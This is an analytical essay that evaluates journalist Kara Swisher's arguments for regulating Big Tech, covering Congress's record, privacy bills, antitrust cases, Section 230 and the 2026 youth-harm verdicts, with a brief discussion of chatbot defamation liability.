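# Kara Swisher's case for regulating Big Tech and its lessons for AI

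## Kara Swisher and her charge that Congress failed to regulate tech

Kara Swisher is an American journalist who has covered the internet business since 1994, first at the Washington Post and then at the Wall Street Journal. She and her colleague Walt Mossberg started the conference and news site All Things Digital and, in 2014, the news site Recode. She wrote an opinion column for the New York Times from 2018 to 2022. She now hosts the interview podcast *On with Kara Swisher* and, with the entrepreneur Scott Galloway, the news podcast *Pivot*. Her memoir *Burn Book*, published in February 2024, describes her love of technology and her case against the people who run it.

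Swisher's authority comes from access. She persuaded Steve Jobs and Bill Gates to appear on stage together, and Sloan (2026) recounts in *‘Podcasts are the NBA’* that she questioned Mark Zuckerberg until he broke into a sweat. Lately Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris and Pete Buttigieg have been on her shows, and in October 2026 she announced a podcast with Hillary Clinton about the midterm elections. Her guests are largely Democrats, and she describes her work as "reported analysis". She is well placed to describe how the companies behaved, but she is an advocate on what Congress should do about them.

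Big Tech means the largest US technology companies, usually Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and Microsoft. Section 230 is a 1996 US law that shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, and protects their right to moderate it. Antitrust law restricts monopolies, as well as mergers and conduct that harm competition. A federal privacy law would be a single national statute on how companies may collect, use and share personal data, which the United States has never had.

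### The argument

Swisher makes nearly all of her case in two interviews: Wolf's *Kara Swisher witnessed the tech revolution*, which CNN ran in 2024, and a 2025 podcast episode from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for free speech and privacy online. Together, the interviews contain four premises and a conclusion.

Swisher first argues that the companies pursue profit, whatever they say about changing the world. "It was always all about the money," she told CNN, and it irked her that they denied it. When one of the EFF hosts suggested that earlier tech leaders had cared more about solving real problems, she replied that they had always had their eye on quarterly profits. Cindy Cohn, EFF's executive director, said the idealists were sincere but "got stomped on by the money". Swisher answered that this inevitably happens. Either account gives little reason to expect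 the companies to restrain themselves for long.

Her next premise is that tech companies are rarely penalized for the harm they cause. She lists teenage girls' loss of self-esteem, the use of people's data without permission, and a drift toward monopoly, and she names Section 230 as one reason the companies have had "no liability for a lot of what they make". Regulators do sometimes penalize them. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, fined Facebook a record $5 billion over privacy violations, though this was less than the company's average monthly revenue that year.

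The premise Swisher illustrates most often is that government regulates other industries that can do comparable harm. "We have more rules and laws on airplanes and cigarettes," she told EFF. At a 2026 investment conference, ETF Trends reported, she said there was more regulation on the deli on her corner than on Meta. She means that almost no rules address what is particular to tech companies' products. The deli line is a joke and isn't literally true, since Meta is subject to securities, tax and employment law like any other large company, and Swisher conceded to CNN that tech firms "have to deal with regular regulation".

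Congress had bills to regulate tech but did not pass them. Swisher mentions privacy legislation, updates to antitrust law, and algorithmic transparency, which would require companies to disclose how their systems choose what people see. She doesn't claim these ideas as her own, and she acknowledges that "lots of legislators have tried".

Swisher concludes that the companies behaved as companies do and that the public sector let them. She called it "a failure on our part", meaning the government, "the people we elect, and our pressure on them". She also blames voters for treating free maps and dating services as gifts, when they were giving up their data in return and their taxes had often paid for the underlying research.

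### The comparison with airlines

Much of the argument depends on the words "comparable harm". Swisher's favorite illustration in 2024 was the Alaska Airlines accident of January 5, when a Boeing 737-9 MAX lost a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, in mid-flight. "How many planes were grounded? 750," she told CNN. "There's a million investigations." She said people lost their jobs, whereas nobody in tech had lost one over what social media did to girls.

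The Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator, grounded about 171 planes (FAA, 2024), so Swisher's figure is more than four times too high. The rest of her account is sounder. Within a week the agency had opened an investigation into Boeing and announced an audit of the production line and its suppliers. On January 24, it announced that it would not let Boeing expand MAX production and set out an inspection that each grounded plane had to pass before flying again (FAA, 2024). The head of Boeing's 737 MAX program left the company the following month.

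Her point depends only on the speed and force of that response, so it holds whether 171 planes were grounded or 750. A regulator grounded every affected aircraft on its own authority and held the manufacturer responsible for the fault. No federal agency can suspend a social media feature in that way while it investigates.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A loose door plug is a single fault that an inspector can find. Swisher's claim that the fall in girls' self-esteem is "directly due to social media" concerns averages across millions of people, and researchers still dispute the size of the effect. A rule on how a platform displays posts may also be a rule about speech, which has constitutional protection that airliners lack. Finally, the FAA was already regulating the manufacturer when the accident happened, so the accident is better evidence for holding companies accountable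 after harm than for regulating them to prevent it.

Cigarettes, which she mentions only in passing, are a closer parallel. Their harm is slow and statistical, and manufacturers spent years denying it. But the history of tobacco also weakens her remark to CNN that "we regulate every other industry" without fuss. The Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products until 2009. Although Congress has been strikingly passive about tech compared with aviation, the delay over tobacco makes its slowness look more ordinary.

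### Testing the claim of "zero" laws

Wolf suggested to Swisher that in all her years covering tech there had not been "a single major regulatory law" on the industry. Swisher replied, "No, actually zero," which is mistaken as a count of statutes.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13, but only if the service is aimed at children or actually knows the user's age. Google paid $170 million in 2019 to settle charges that YouTube had broken this law. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which removed part of websites' protection under Section 230, exposing them to some lawsuits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. The INFORM Consumers Act of 2022 requires online marketplaces such as Amazon to verify the identity of their high-volume sellers.

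Congress passed two more laws after the CNN interview. In April 2024 it required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's US business or lose access to the American market. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Brookings' *Addressing overlooked AI harms beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that the act also gives platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid notice from the victim. Both measures were already law when Swisher told EFF in mid-2025 that lawmakers "haven't passed a thing".

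In 2026 several bills came close:

- The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which would make platforms adopt "reasonable policies" against certain harms to children, passed the House on June 29 by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).
- A Senate committee unanimously approved a stricter rival, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), in August, as Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, reported. Neither bill had become law by October 9, when Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) found the two chambers still divided.
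- The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, passed the Senate in January. The House had still not voted on it in mid-November, according to the vote tracker in Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*.
- A Republican privacy bill, the Secure Data Act, got a House committee hearing on June 3, as i2Coalition's *Internet Infrastructure Policy Brief* (2026) noted.

Congress has passed no general law on how the largest tech companies collect adults' data, rank what people see or use their market power. "Zero" is too strong, because Congress has passed narrower laws on young children's data, sex trafficking, sellers' identities, one foreign-owned app and intimate images, but a company can obey all of them and keep its business model.

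Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) reach much the same judgment in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*: "We never regulated the issues posed by these foundational markets run by Big Tech," meaning markets such as search, app stores and cloud computing. They use the term "regulatory debt" for the government's practice of stretching laws from other eras and industries to fit in the meantime. They are arguing for a new federal agency, so they have a stake in the diagnosis, but their description leaves room for enforcement that Swisher's "zero" leaves out. Her charge is fair against Congress but too broad against the government as a whole, because agencies and courts have acted against Big Tech, mostly under old statutes. Swisher makes the same exception when she speaks at more length. She told EFF that nothing really troubles the companies "except for the courts" and some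 regulators.

### Why the bills stalled

Swisher attributes this failure mainly to money. At the 2026 conference, she recalled Bill Gates telling her in the 1990s that he did not care what Washington was doing. ETF Trends paraphrased her as saying that when regulation began to reach the tech giants, they discovered how easy it was to pay off the federal government. She told EFF that they had built "an easy glide path for themselves", and that under President Trump the government had moved from leaving them alone to encouraging them.

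She cites no vote that money changed, and the Gates story suggests that the hands-off approach came before the lobbying. In 1996, before Google or Facebook existed, Congress wrote into Section 230 that US policy was to keep the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Cohn made a similar point to Swisher, that the industry grew up when deregulation was in fashion and took full advantage of it.

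Lobbying better explains what happened later. Steven Pearlstein, a former Washington Post columnist, recalled that when Congress convened in 2021, a law to rein in Big Tech "looked like a good bet" because both parties wanted one. Antitrust bills then cleared a Senate committee with votes from both parties. The industry campaigned hard against them, and they never reached the Senate floor. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, suggests why such campaigns work. Congressional committees employ just over half as many staff as they did at their peak in the early 1990s, so members have few experts of their own, and lobbyists often shape or write the text of bills. On this account, companies can gain influence without buying anyone's support, by supplying expertise that Congress stopped paying for.

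Disagreement among people who all want a law is a separate obstacle, as the children's online safety bills of 2026 show. KOSA would impose a "duty of care", a legal obligation on platforms to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders and depression. The House bill omits that duty. Its sponsors settled for a weaker "reasonable policies" standard and, to win over Democrats, let states pass tougher laws. Senators from both parties, including the Republican Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opposed the House version as too weak. When Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, an objection from the Republican Rand Paul was enough to stop it. Roll Call reported that members in each chamber now treat the duty of care as a red line. Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, described the same pattern across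 digital policy that July, with old disputes unresolved both between and within the parties. Tech companies oppose KOSA too, so industry influence can't be ruled out, but bribery is a poor description of a Congress in which one chamber passed a bill by a wide margin and a committee of the other unanimously approved a stricter one.

Swisher's account is weakest on free speech. She told CNN that people with "bad intent" use the First Amendment to block real laws, and that "a lot of these companies do that". But some of the most effective opponents of such laws are civil liberties groups with no platform to protect. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argued against the KIDS Act that government may pursue people who misuse a means of communication but may not "redesign the architecture of the places we use for speech". Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation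 warned that the bill would push platforms to check everyone's age with identity documents or facial scans.

EFF also hosted Swisher in 2025 for an interview in which she complained that Congress had passed nothing. Cohn told her that EFF often agrees with lawmakers about a harm but thinks the proposed remedy "is a terrible idea". Swisher said "Absolutely" and went back to the companies' indifference. At the end of that year, EFF (2025) counted nearly twenty federal proposals on age verification and online safety and celebrated that all of them had stalled, which it credited to "strong opposition", including its own. Swisher's argument doesn't account for bills that deserved to fail. She blames a lack of will for the failure of some bills that people who share her view of the companies considered bad.

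The fear of slowing innovation has figured more in the debate over AI than in the debate over the children's bills. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the Trump administration defended its effort to curb state AI rules as necessary for competition with China. Swisher partly shares the worry. She told EFF she wanted enough regulation to keep people safe and "not too much", because "you don't want the government deciding everything".

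Swisher's 2024 charge that voters were indifferent has since become harder to support. In November 2026, voters gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Incoming committee chairs have promised many investigations into tech companies, which Congress can open without the president's approval. A privacy or antitrust law would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

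## What she wants from privacy law and antitrust

Swisher's fullest statement of what a privacy law should contain is a list by Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose California district includes Apple's headquarters. In 2018 Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader, asked him to draft principles for protecting people online. He consulted think tanks, tech companies and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and gave Swisher the result. She published it that October in her column *Introducing the Internet Bill of Rights* (The New York Times, 2018).

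### The Internet Bill of Rights

Five of the ten principles deal directly with personal data. They would give people the right:

- to know what data companies collect about them and how companies use it
- to "opt-in" consent, meaning that nobody may collect or share their data until they agree (under "opt-out", collection goes ahead until they object)
- to obtain, correct or delete the data a company holds, "where context appropriate and with a fair process"
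- to security for their data, and timely notice of a breach
- to move their data from one network to another, usually called portability.

The rest cover net neutrality (the rule that internet providers treat all traffic alike), limits on what those providers collect, a choice of platforms, discrimination based on personal data, and a general duty of accountability.

Swisher called it "an admirable list", mainly because she thought it overdue. She found the right to know about data collection "dead obvious" and thought Congress should have made it law in the early 2000s. She nicknamed the opt-in principle the "anti-Cambridge Analytica rule", after the political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. She was warier of deletion. Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people have some search results about themselves removed, would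 conflict with the First Amendment in the United States. Khanna had added his caveat about context partly to stop people from erasing mere criticism.

She still expected the list to fail. Turning it into law would be "like pushing back the ocean", because many of the companies made their money by gathering as much data as they could. Khanna was more hopeful. He wanted the House to pass a law by July 2019, according to *Silicon Valley congressman unveils an Internet Bill of Rights* (2018), a report on his office's website. But he told Swisher to think of it as a 15-year fight. Democrats won the House a month after the column appeared, but eight years later there is still no such law.

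Khanna's list also has a weakness that Swisher didn't address. Most of its protection depends on consent, and people tend to agree to whatever terms they must accept to use a service. The main alternative is data minimization, a legal limit on what a company may collect even if the user agrees to more. The list applies a similar limit only to internet access providers, and even they could avoid it by getting consent.

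### What she still asks for

Swisher called again for an "internet bill of rights" in January 2021, according to GZERO Media's *How can the Biden administration rein in Big Tech?* That spring she said on a University of Chicago podcast that opt-in was "totally fair", since companies hide the opt-out and people never use it. In her 2024 interview with Wolf she asked for privacy and algorithmic transparency laws, and for "easy things" such as notification of data breaches. "Stop pontificating and just go for the wallet," she said that June in Zoomer's *Kara Swisher Disses a Few Tech Titans in Burn Book* (2024). Her 2025 list for EFF was much the same, but with data protection instead of breach notification. In January 2026, on CNN's *Inside Politics* (2026), she said only that "of course, there should be privacy legislation".

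She has made the demand steadily but has never returned to the detail of the 2018 column. That detail matters for rules such as breach notice. All fifty states already require companies to tell residents when certain kinds of personal data leak, so a federal law would mostly replace fifty standards with one. Whether that helped anyone would depend on how strict the federal standard was.

Algorithmic transparency is vaguer still. It could mean telling users why they see a post, giving outside researchers access to a platform's data, or opening the system to a regulator, and Swisher doesn't say which she wants. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some of each. Publishing the code alone achieves little. Twitter released much of its recommendation code in 2023, but outsiders could not tell from it what a given user would see, because that also depends on data and trained models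 that the company kept private. American law also limits what companies can be forced to disclose. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because it probably compelled speech. A transparency law confined to how a system ranks posts might survive, but its drafters would have to take that ruling into account.

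### Federal bills and state laws

Congress came closest to a general privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill never reached the House floor. Pelosi, who was Speaker by then, objected that it would weaken the protection Californians already had. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, considered the bill's enforcement too weak. AEI's *The Expansive and Expensive American Privacy Rights Act* describes her as one of the main Senate holdouts on such bills.

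In April 2024 Cantwell and the Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers published their own draft, the American Privacy Rights Act. It would have replaced the states' general privacy laws and given individuals a private right of action, meaning they could sue companies that broke the law. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, opposed that right and gave the bill "no chance of passing" (Communications Daily, *Cruz Sees 'No Chance' for Privacy Bill; Cantwell Ready to Move*, 2024). The House committee canceled its vote in June after Republican leaders objected, and by July the bill was "seemingly squashed" (Miller, *Transcript*, 2024).

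House Republicans wrote the 2026 version, the SECURE Data Act. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), the bill would let people correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of profiling that leads to decisions with legal effect. Companies would need opt-in consent only for sensitive data. The bill has no private right of action and would override state laws on the same subjects.

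That covers a fair amount of Khanna's list, but it reverses his rule on consent. Its minimization clause limits companies to the data "reasonably necessary" for the purposes they disclose. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the June hearing that this lets companies collect whatever they want as long as they mention it in a privacy policy. Some Republicans had doubts too. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted "a blatant opt-in" for data sharing, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted that he often scrolls through privacy policies and clicks "yes".

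Meanwhile, 22 states have their own general privacy laws. Most give residents rights to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of its sale, and leave enforcement to the state attorney general. Some go further. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data, and Californians can use a single request to tell every registered data broker, a company that trades in personal information, to delete their records. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said the Republican bill would end both protections. In September, Quinlan (2026) reported in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that experts saw little prospect of a federal law this year. Any bill not passed by early January lapses when this Congress ends.

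Swisher's 2018 prediction was therefore right, but her explanation is incomplete. Most lawmakers on the committees wanted some privacy law. They disagreed about whether it should override state laws and whether individuals could sue, and her calls for a national law leave both questions open. Companies have a large stake in both, so the business model is still part of the explanation.

These bills also illustrate Cindy Cohn's objection that a real harm does not make every proposed remedy a good one. In the 2025 EFF interview, Cohn asked Swisher which rules would have an effect without becoming "yet another cudgel" for the companies. "Well any, any would be good," Swisher replied. But the SECURE Data Act, which would be the national privacy law she says the country lacks, could be a step backward for people in Maryland and California.

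A more common objection is the cost of compliance. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and engineers over billions in revenue, and a small one can't, so a privacy law could entrench the firms it targets. Business groups now use this point to argue for a single federal law. The head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce told the June hearing that small firms struggle with differing state rules, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Lawmakers can meet much of this objection with a size threshold. The SECURE Data Act covers businesses that handle the data of more than 200,000 consumers a year and have at least $25 million in revenue, or that handle the data of 100,000 and earn a quarter of their revenue from selling it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *U.S. House Committee Releases SECURE Data Act* (2026). Swisher hasn't answered the objection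 directly, though she told CNN that the Biden administration should have thought more about startups.

### Competition as the cure

Her case for antitrust begins with the claim that dominant companies have little reason to improve. In a June 2019 Vergecast appearance, excerpted in The Verge's *Big Tech's problem is its lack of competition*, she said there had been no new search engine "since forever" and no substantial new social network since Snapchat in 2011. She argued that nobody would try to build a "safe YouTube" or a "safe Facebook" because a newcomer could not beat the incumbents at their current size. Tech executives had just said at her Code conference that they needed to be big to solve the problems people complained about. She disagreed, arguing that their size had caused those problems.

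It is a good retort, but it doesn't refute the executives' argument. In 2021 Swisher herself said that the platforms were profitable because they monitored users' posts too little, and that monitoring is expensive. The smaller companies created by a breakup would have less money for it.

Events since 2019 have also tested her theory. TikTok was already spreading in the United States when she spoke, and it became the rival she thought impossible, although it had a rich Chinese parent company. When one of the EFF hosts mentioned that TikTok had given Instagram real competition, she answered, "There's nothing like competition, making things better." But Instagram responded with Reels, an endless feed of short videos much like TikTok's. Companies funded by advertising compete for attention, and a safer product may hold less of it. An independent Instagram would still have the same reason to collect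 data.

WhatsApp is better evidence for her side. As an independent company, it promised users no advertising and collected little data about them. Facebook bought it in 2014, and in 2016 WhatsApp began sharing users' phone numbers with Facebook to help target ads. WhatsApp had competed on privacy, and the merger weakened that competition. Swisher has never relied on competition alone. On The Vergecast, she said she also wanted more privacy regulation, with "real teeth".

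By 2025 she was describing the problem differently, telling EFF that she wanted technology "not controlled by a small group of homogeneous people". In 2026 Calcalist's *The connection between Donald Trump and the tech elite* quoted her on a "homogeneous group of very wealthy people who control everything". She had given her reason in 2021, when she said platforms were unsafe partly because the white men who built them had never felt unsafe. This may explain how some products went wrong, but antitrust law doesn't address who runs a company. Courts consider market power and conduct, and a breakup could leave more companies with the same sort of people in charge.

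### Enforcement, new statutes and breakups

Swisher is firmest about enforcing existing law. In 2019 she complained that agencies were not using it, and she compared the effect of investigations to that of the roughly 20 tickets she has had on one stretch of road in Washington, where she now slows down. In 2025 she wanted regulators to be free to bring cases and to scrutinize acquisitions more, since big companies kill small ones "in the crib". Her favorite precedent is the government's case against Microsoft, without which, she says, Google would not exist. This view is common and plausible, but it supports enforcement more than breakups. A judge ordered Microsoft split in 2000, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2001, and the company stayed whole under restrictions on its conduct.

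She asks for updated antitrust laws just as regularly but seldom says what should change. In 2024 she complained to TIME about "the old antitrust rules". She comes closest to a specific proposal when she objects to companies that run a marketplace and also sell in it. She told the University of Chicago podcast that Amazon sells its own batteries alongside other makers' and that Apple Music competes with Spotify on Apple's devices. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, one of the antitrust bills that stalled in the Senate in 2022, would have barred the largest platforms from unfairly favoring their own products.

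Swisher favors breaking up some companies, mainly Google and Facebook. In 2019 she named those two as the main candidates, and said Google might lose YouTube and Facebook might lose Instagram and WhatsApp. She doubted that anyone could separate Prime from Amazon, and she called Apple "tricky". Two years later she supported antitrust only "in some cases", because each company presents its own problems. In 2024 she said in Context's *Q&A* that Google would be worth more in pieces, and that the government would probably seek a breakup. Much of this was thinking aloud in answer to a host's question, and she didn't offer a plan for splitting either company.

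### The cases in court

The government has asked for breakups, but so far it has done badly. Axios' *Big Tech vanquishes Washington* reviewed its record in November 2025, the same week Meta won its case.

| Case | Government's claim | Position in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | It bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in social networking | Meta won at trial |
| Google search | It paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default | Google lost in 2024; the judge refused to make it sell the Chrome browser |
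| Google advertising technology | It monopolized tools that websites use to sell ads | Google lost in April 2025; the judge had yet to choose a remedy |
| Amazon | It punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere | Trial not expected before 2027 |
| Apple | It restricts apps and devices to keep people on the iPhone | Pending, after a judge refused to dismiss it |

Google appealed in the search case in January 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission appealed the Meta ruling a few days later. The Justice Department filed its own appeal in the search case in early February.

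Axios' headline is too sweeping. The government has twice proved that Google broke the Sherman Act of 1890, so the old law can apply to a modern platform. The remedy in the search case was milder than the Justice Department wanted, but it was more than a fine. The judge banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals.

Meta's victory supports the complaint Swisher made on The Vergecast about enforcement more than her view that the statutes need updating. The commission sued in 2020 and defined a market that included Snapchat but not TikTok. By the time of the ruling, the judge found that definition out of date, and the commission had to show that Meta currently held a monopoly. A law that required a dominant company to justify buying a rival would have avoided that problem. But existing merger law already allowed the commission to challenge the purchase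 of Instagram in 2012, and it investigated and let the deal through.

The record supports a narrower claim than hers. Antitrust cases take so long that the market may have changed by the time a judge rules. Rules like those in the stalled Senate bill would act sooner because they apply before anyone proves a monopoly. Opponents can reply that a market that changes so fast needs less help from the law, and one of Swisher's own remarks supports them. She told Context in 2024 that AI was disrupting Google because the company had never innovated beyond its core product. But she also said that there had been no innovation in search after Google won, which means users waited a long time for a rival.

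## Section 230, legal liability and the protection of children

Privacy and antitrust laws depend largely on regulators to enforce them. Swisher puts at least as much faith in lawsuits by people the companies have harmed, but Section 230 has blocked many of those lawsuits.

### How the law works

Before 1996, American courts held a publisher such as a newspaper liable for a defamatory statement as if it had made the statement itself. A distributor such as a bookshop was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was selling. Under this distinction, two early internet rulings made it safest for a service to moderate nothing, as Franks (2023) told a House committee in *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*. In 1991 a federal court ruled that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory post, because it didn't screen its forums and so had no notice of what was in them. In 1995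 a New York court ruled against a rival service, Prodigy, over posts that accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy tried to screen out offensive material, and the court decided that this "editorial control" made it a publisher.

Congress wrote Section 230 to undo the Prodigy ruling. Under one clause, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. Another protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

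A 1997 appeals court decision, *Zeran v. America Online*, made the first clause much stronger. An anonymous user had advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and given Kenneth Zeran's phone number as the contact. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL. The court held that AOL was immune even after his complaints, reasoning that services would otherwise delete anything that anyone objected to. Most courts have followed *Zeran*, but Franks, a law professor who also leads a group campaigning against online abuse, thinks the court misread the statute. She argues that Congress wrote "publisher" and left distributors' liability unchanged.

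Section 230 has never protected companies from liability for content they create themselves. It also does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, so record labels could always sue over pirated songs.

### One false claim, three ways to spread it

Suppose a user falsely posts that a local dentist has a conviction for fraud. The dentist can sue the user but not the service, even if she has told the service that the post is false and it has refused to take the post down. She can't sue people who pass the post on either, because Section 230 also protects users who retweet or forward, as EFF's *The Big Internet Companies Are Too Powerful* pointed out in 2020.

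If the service's algorithm recommends the post to thousands of the dentist's patients, the outcome is less certain and depends partly on where she sues. Most courts have still applied Section 230, because choosing what to display is what publishers do. The Supreme Court considered the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 but decided the case without answering it. Franks and another law professor, Kate Klonick, backed opposite sides in that case and debated it on the National Constitution Center's *Future of the Internet*. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed with most other courts. TikTok had recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it, and the court let her mother sue because it regarded the recommendation as TikTok's own speech.

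A chatbot might also make up the conviction when someone asks it about dentists. In that case no user wrote the claim, and the company probably isn't protected, because Section 230 covers only information from "another" provider. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this problem during the *Gonzalez* argument. Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, had already argued that the law wouldn't protect AI-generated text. He debated the point with Jess Miers of the industry group Chamber of Progress in Lawfare's *Does Section 230 Protect ChatGPT?*

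An AI company may win a defamation suit even without Section 230's protection. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT produced a false accusation that he had embezzled money. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it.

### What Swisher wants changed

In January 2021 Swisher held social media companies responsible for the attack on the Capitol, according to GZERO Media's *Kara Swisher on Big Tech’s Big Problem*. Three years later she told Wolf that tech companies had "had a pass with Section 230". Justice Elena Kagan had used the same word in *Gonzalez*, asking why the tech industry "gets a pass" while other industries pay for the harm they do. Swisher didn't name Section 230 when she listed the missing laws for EFF in 2025. But in an interview that aired on CNN's *Businesses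 Bet Big On Artificial Intelligence Going Into New Year* in January 2026, she said that "liability will take care of a lot of stuff", and that there were so many problems because "we can't sue them".

In these remarks, Swisher criticizes the law but doesn't say how to amend it. She doesn't appear to have published proposed text for repealing Section 230, narrowing it or excluding algorithms from it, either in her Times years or since, so it is impossible to tell whether she has changed her mind about the remedy.

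Full repeal would work against Swisher's wish for platforms to remove antisemitic posts. She complained to Wolf that platforms cite the First Amendment to justify keeping such posts, although they are private companies and may remove what they like. She is right about the First Amendment, which restrains only the government, but Section 230 lets a platform remove those posts without risking the liability that Prodigy faced. An exception for recommendation algorithms would suit her aims better, though lawmakers would have to decide whether it also covered search engines, which can't work without ranking their results.

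### Would a weaker shield help?

Much of what people dislike on social media is legal. The First Amendment protects hate speech online, so repealing Section 230 would not usually make a racist post illegal. The New York Times once had to correct an article that attributed this protection to Section 230, and Techdirt's *Your ‘Simple Solution’ To Section 230 Is Bad* brought up the correction when the Times published another critic of the law.

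Techdirt, a technology blog that has long defended Section 230, considers early dismissal the law's real benefit, because a judge can throw out a weak case before the expensive stages begin. Without Section 230, a site might still win on First Amendment grounds, but only after a fight that Techdirt calls "impossibly expensive" for individuals and smaller providers. Techdirt is an advocate, but Meta can clearly afford years of litigation that a volunteer-run forum can't. EFF cites the 2018 sex-trafficking law FOSTA as a warning. Several small dating sites closed immediately rather than take on the new legal risk, and within weeks Facebook, which had supported the law, announced its own dating service.

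Franks replies that newspapers and broadcasters also deal in speech, can be sued, and haven't collapsed. She adds that courts have used Section 230 to protect businesses that have little to do with speech, such as a website that matched gun sellers with buyers. She points out that removing immunity doesn't make anyone liable, because the plaintiff still has to prove a case. And lawsuits force companies to hand over internal documents, which can be valuable even if the plaintiff loses.

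She proposes two amendments. One would replace "information" with "speech" in the main clause, so that a company would have to show that the material was speech before claiming protection. The other would deny protection to a service that encourages or solicits harmful speech, makes money from it, or is deliberately indifferent to the harm. Any platform funded by advertising makes money from nearly everything its users post, so the second amendment could leave these platforms with little protection. A test of deliberate indifference alone would be narrower, and would have helped Zeran.

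The objection is strong against repeal but weaker against a change of that kind. Defamation and threats were never protected speech, and a duty to act on credible complaints about them would not make a platform liable for every post. The duty would cause some wrongful removals, and small sites would need some relief from the cost. Politics is another reason for caution. Members of both parties have backed repeal, and Miers told the Columbia Journalism Review that Democrats who supported it were giving the Trump administration a tool to control online speech.

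Some critics of the platforms would rather leave Section 230 alone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *To Repeal or Not to Repeal Is Not the Question* argues that repeal would do little, and instead proposes laws on privacy, transparency and the ability to leave a platform easily. At a March 2026 hearing, covered in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230*, the institute's Nadine Farid Johnson suggested that if Congress does change Section 230, it should protect only platforms that meet privacy and transparency standards. That would combine the liability Swisher demands with the privacy and transparency laws she has sought for years.

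To avoid the free speech problem, Swisher looks for measures that have "nothing to do with the First Amendment", such as labels that distinguish AI-generated pictures from real ones and information about where material comes from (provenance). Companies can adopt these voluntarily without raising a constitutional question, but a law that requires them raises one because it compels speech. Courts tend to accept short factual disclosures in commerce, so a requirement for a plain "AI-generated" tag has a fair chance of being upheld. But in 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, in part because the label it required was so large that it would have spoiled a parody.

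### The 2026 trials

In March 2026, less than three months after Swisher said "we can't sue them", two juries found against Meta. A California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user with addictive features. On Pivot's *Meta and YouTube Lose in Court* (2026), Swisher put the damages at $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for YouTube. TikTok and Snapchat had settled before the trial. In New Mexico, where the state had sued, a jury found that Meta had failed to protect young people from dangers on its platforms, and the company was ordered to pay $375 million.

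Congress had not changed Section 230, but the plaintiffs got around it by suing over how the companies had built their products rather than what users had posted. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* lists the features at issue, including recommendation algorithms, "beauty" filters, infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications. Critics of this approach reply that infinite scroll would hurt nobody if the posts were dull, so a claim about design is often really a claim about speech. Platformer was more worried that encrypted messaging was also used against Meta in the New Mexico case. Encryption hides predators' messages from investigators, but it also keeps everyone else's messages private.

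Swisher called the New Mexico award "a parking ticket" because Meta's revenue in the previous quarter was 160 times as large. Her co-host Scott Galloway thought the verdicts mattered because they strengthened hundreds or thousands of similar cases. He wrongly called them legal precedent, which jury verdicts don't set, but lawyers on both sides use early verdicts to decide what a settlement is worth. Swisher's old story that she slowed down only after about 20 traffic tickets supports Galloway's view that the verdicts matter.

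She also expected the documents from these cases to be "brutal" for the companies, and compared their interest in pre-teens to Joe Camel, the cartoon character that advertised cigarettes. She advised Mark Zuckerberg to "just pay the money and fix it". The verdicts support her belief in liability, but they make it harder to argue that Congress must first remove Section 230's protection.

### Social media and girls' self-esteem

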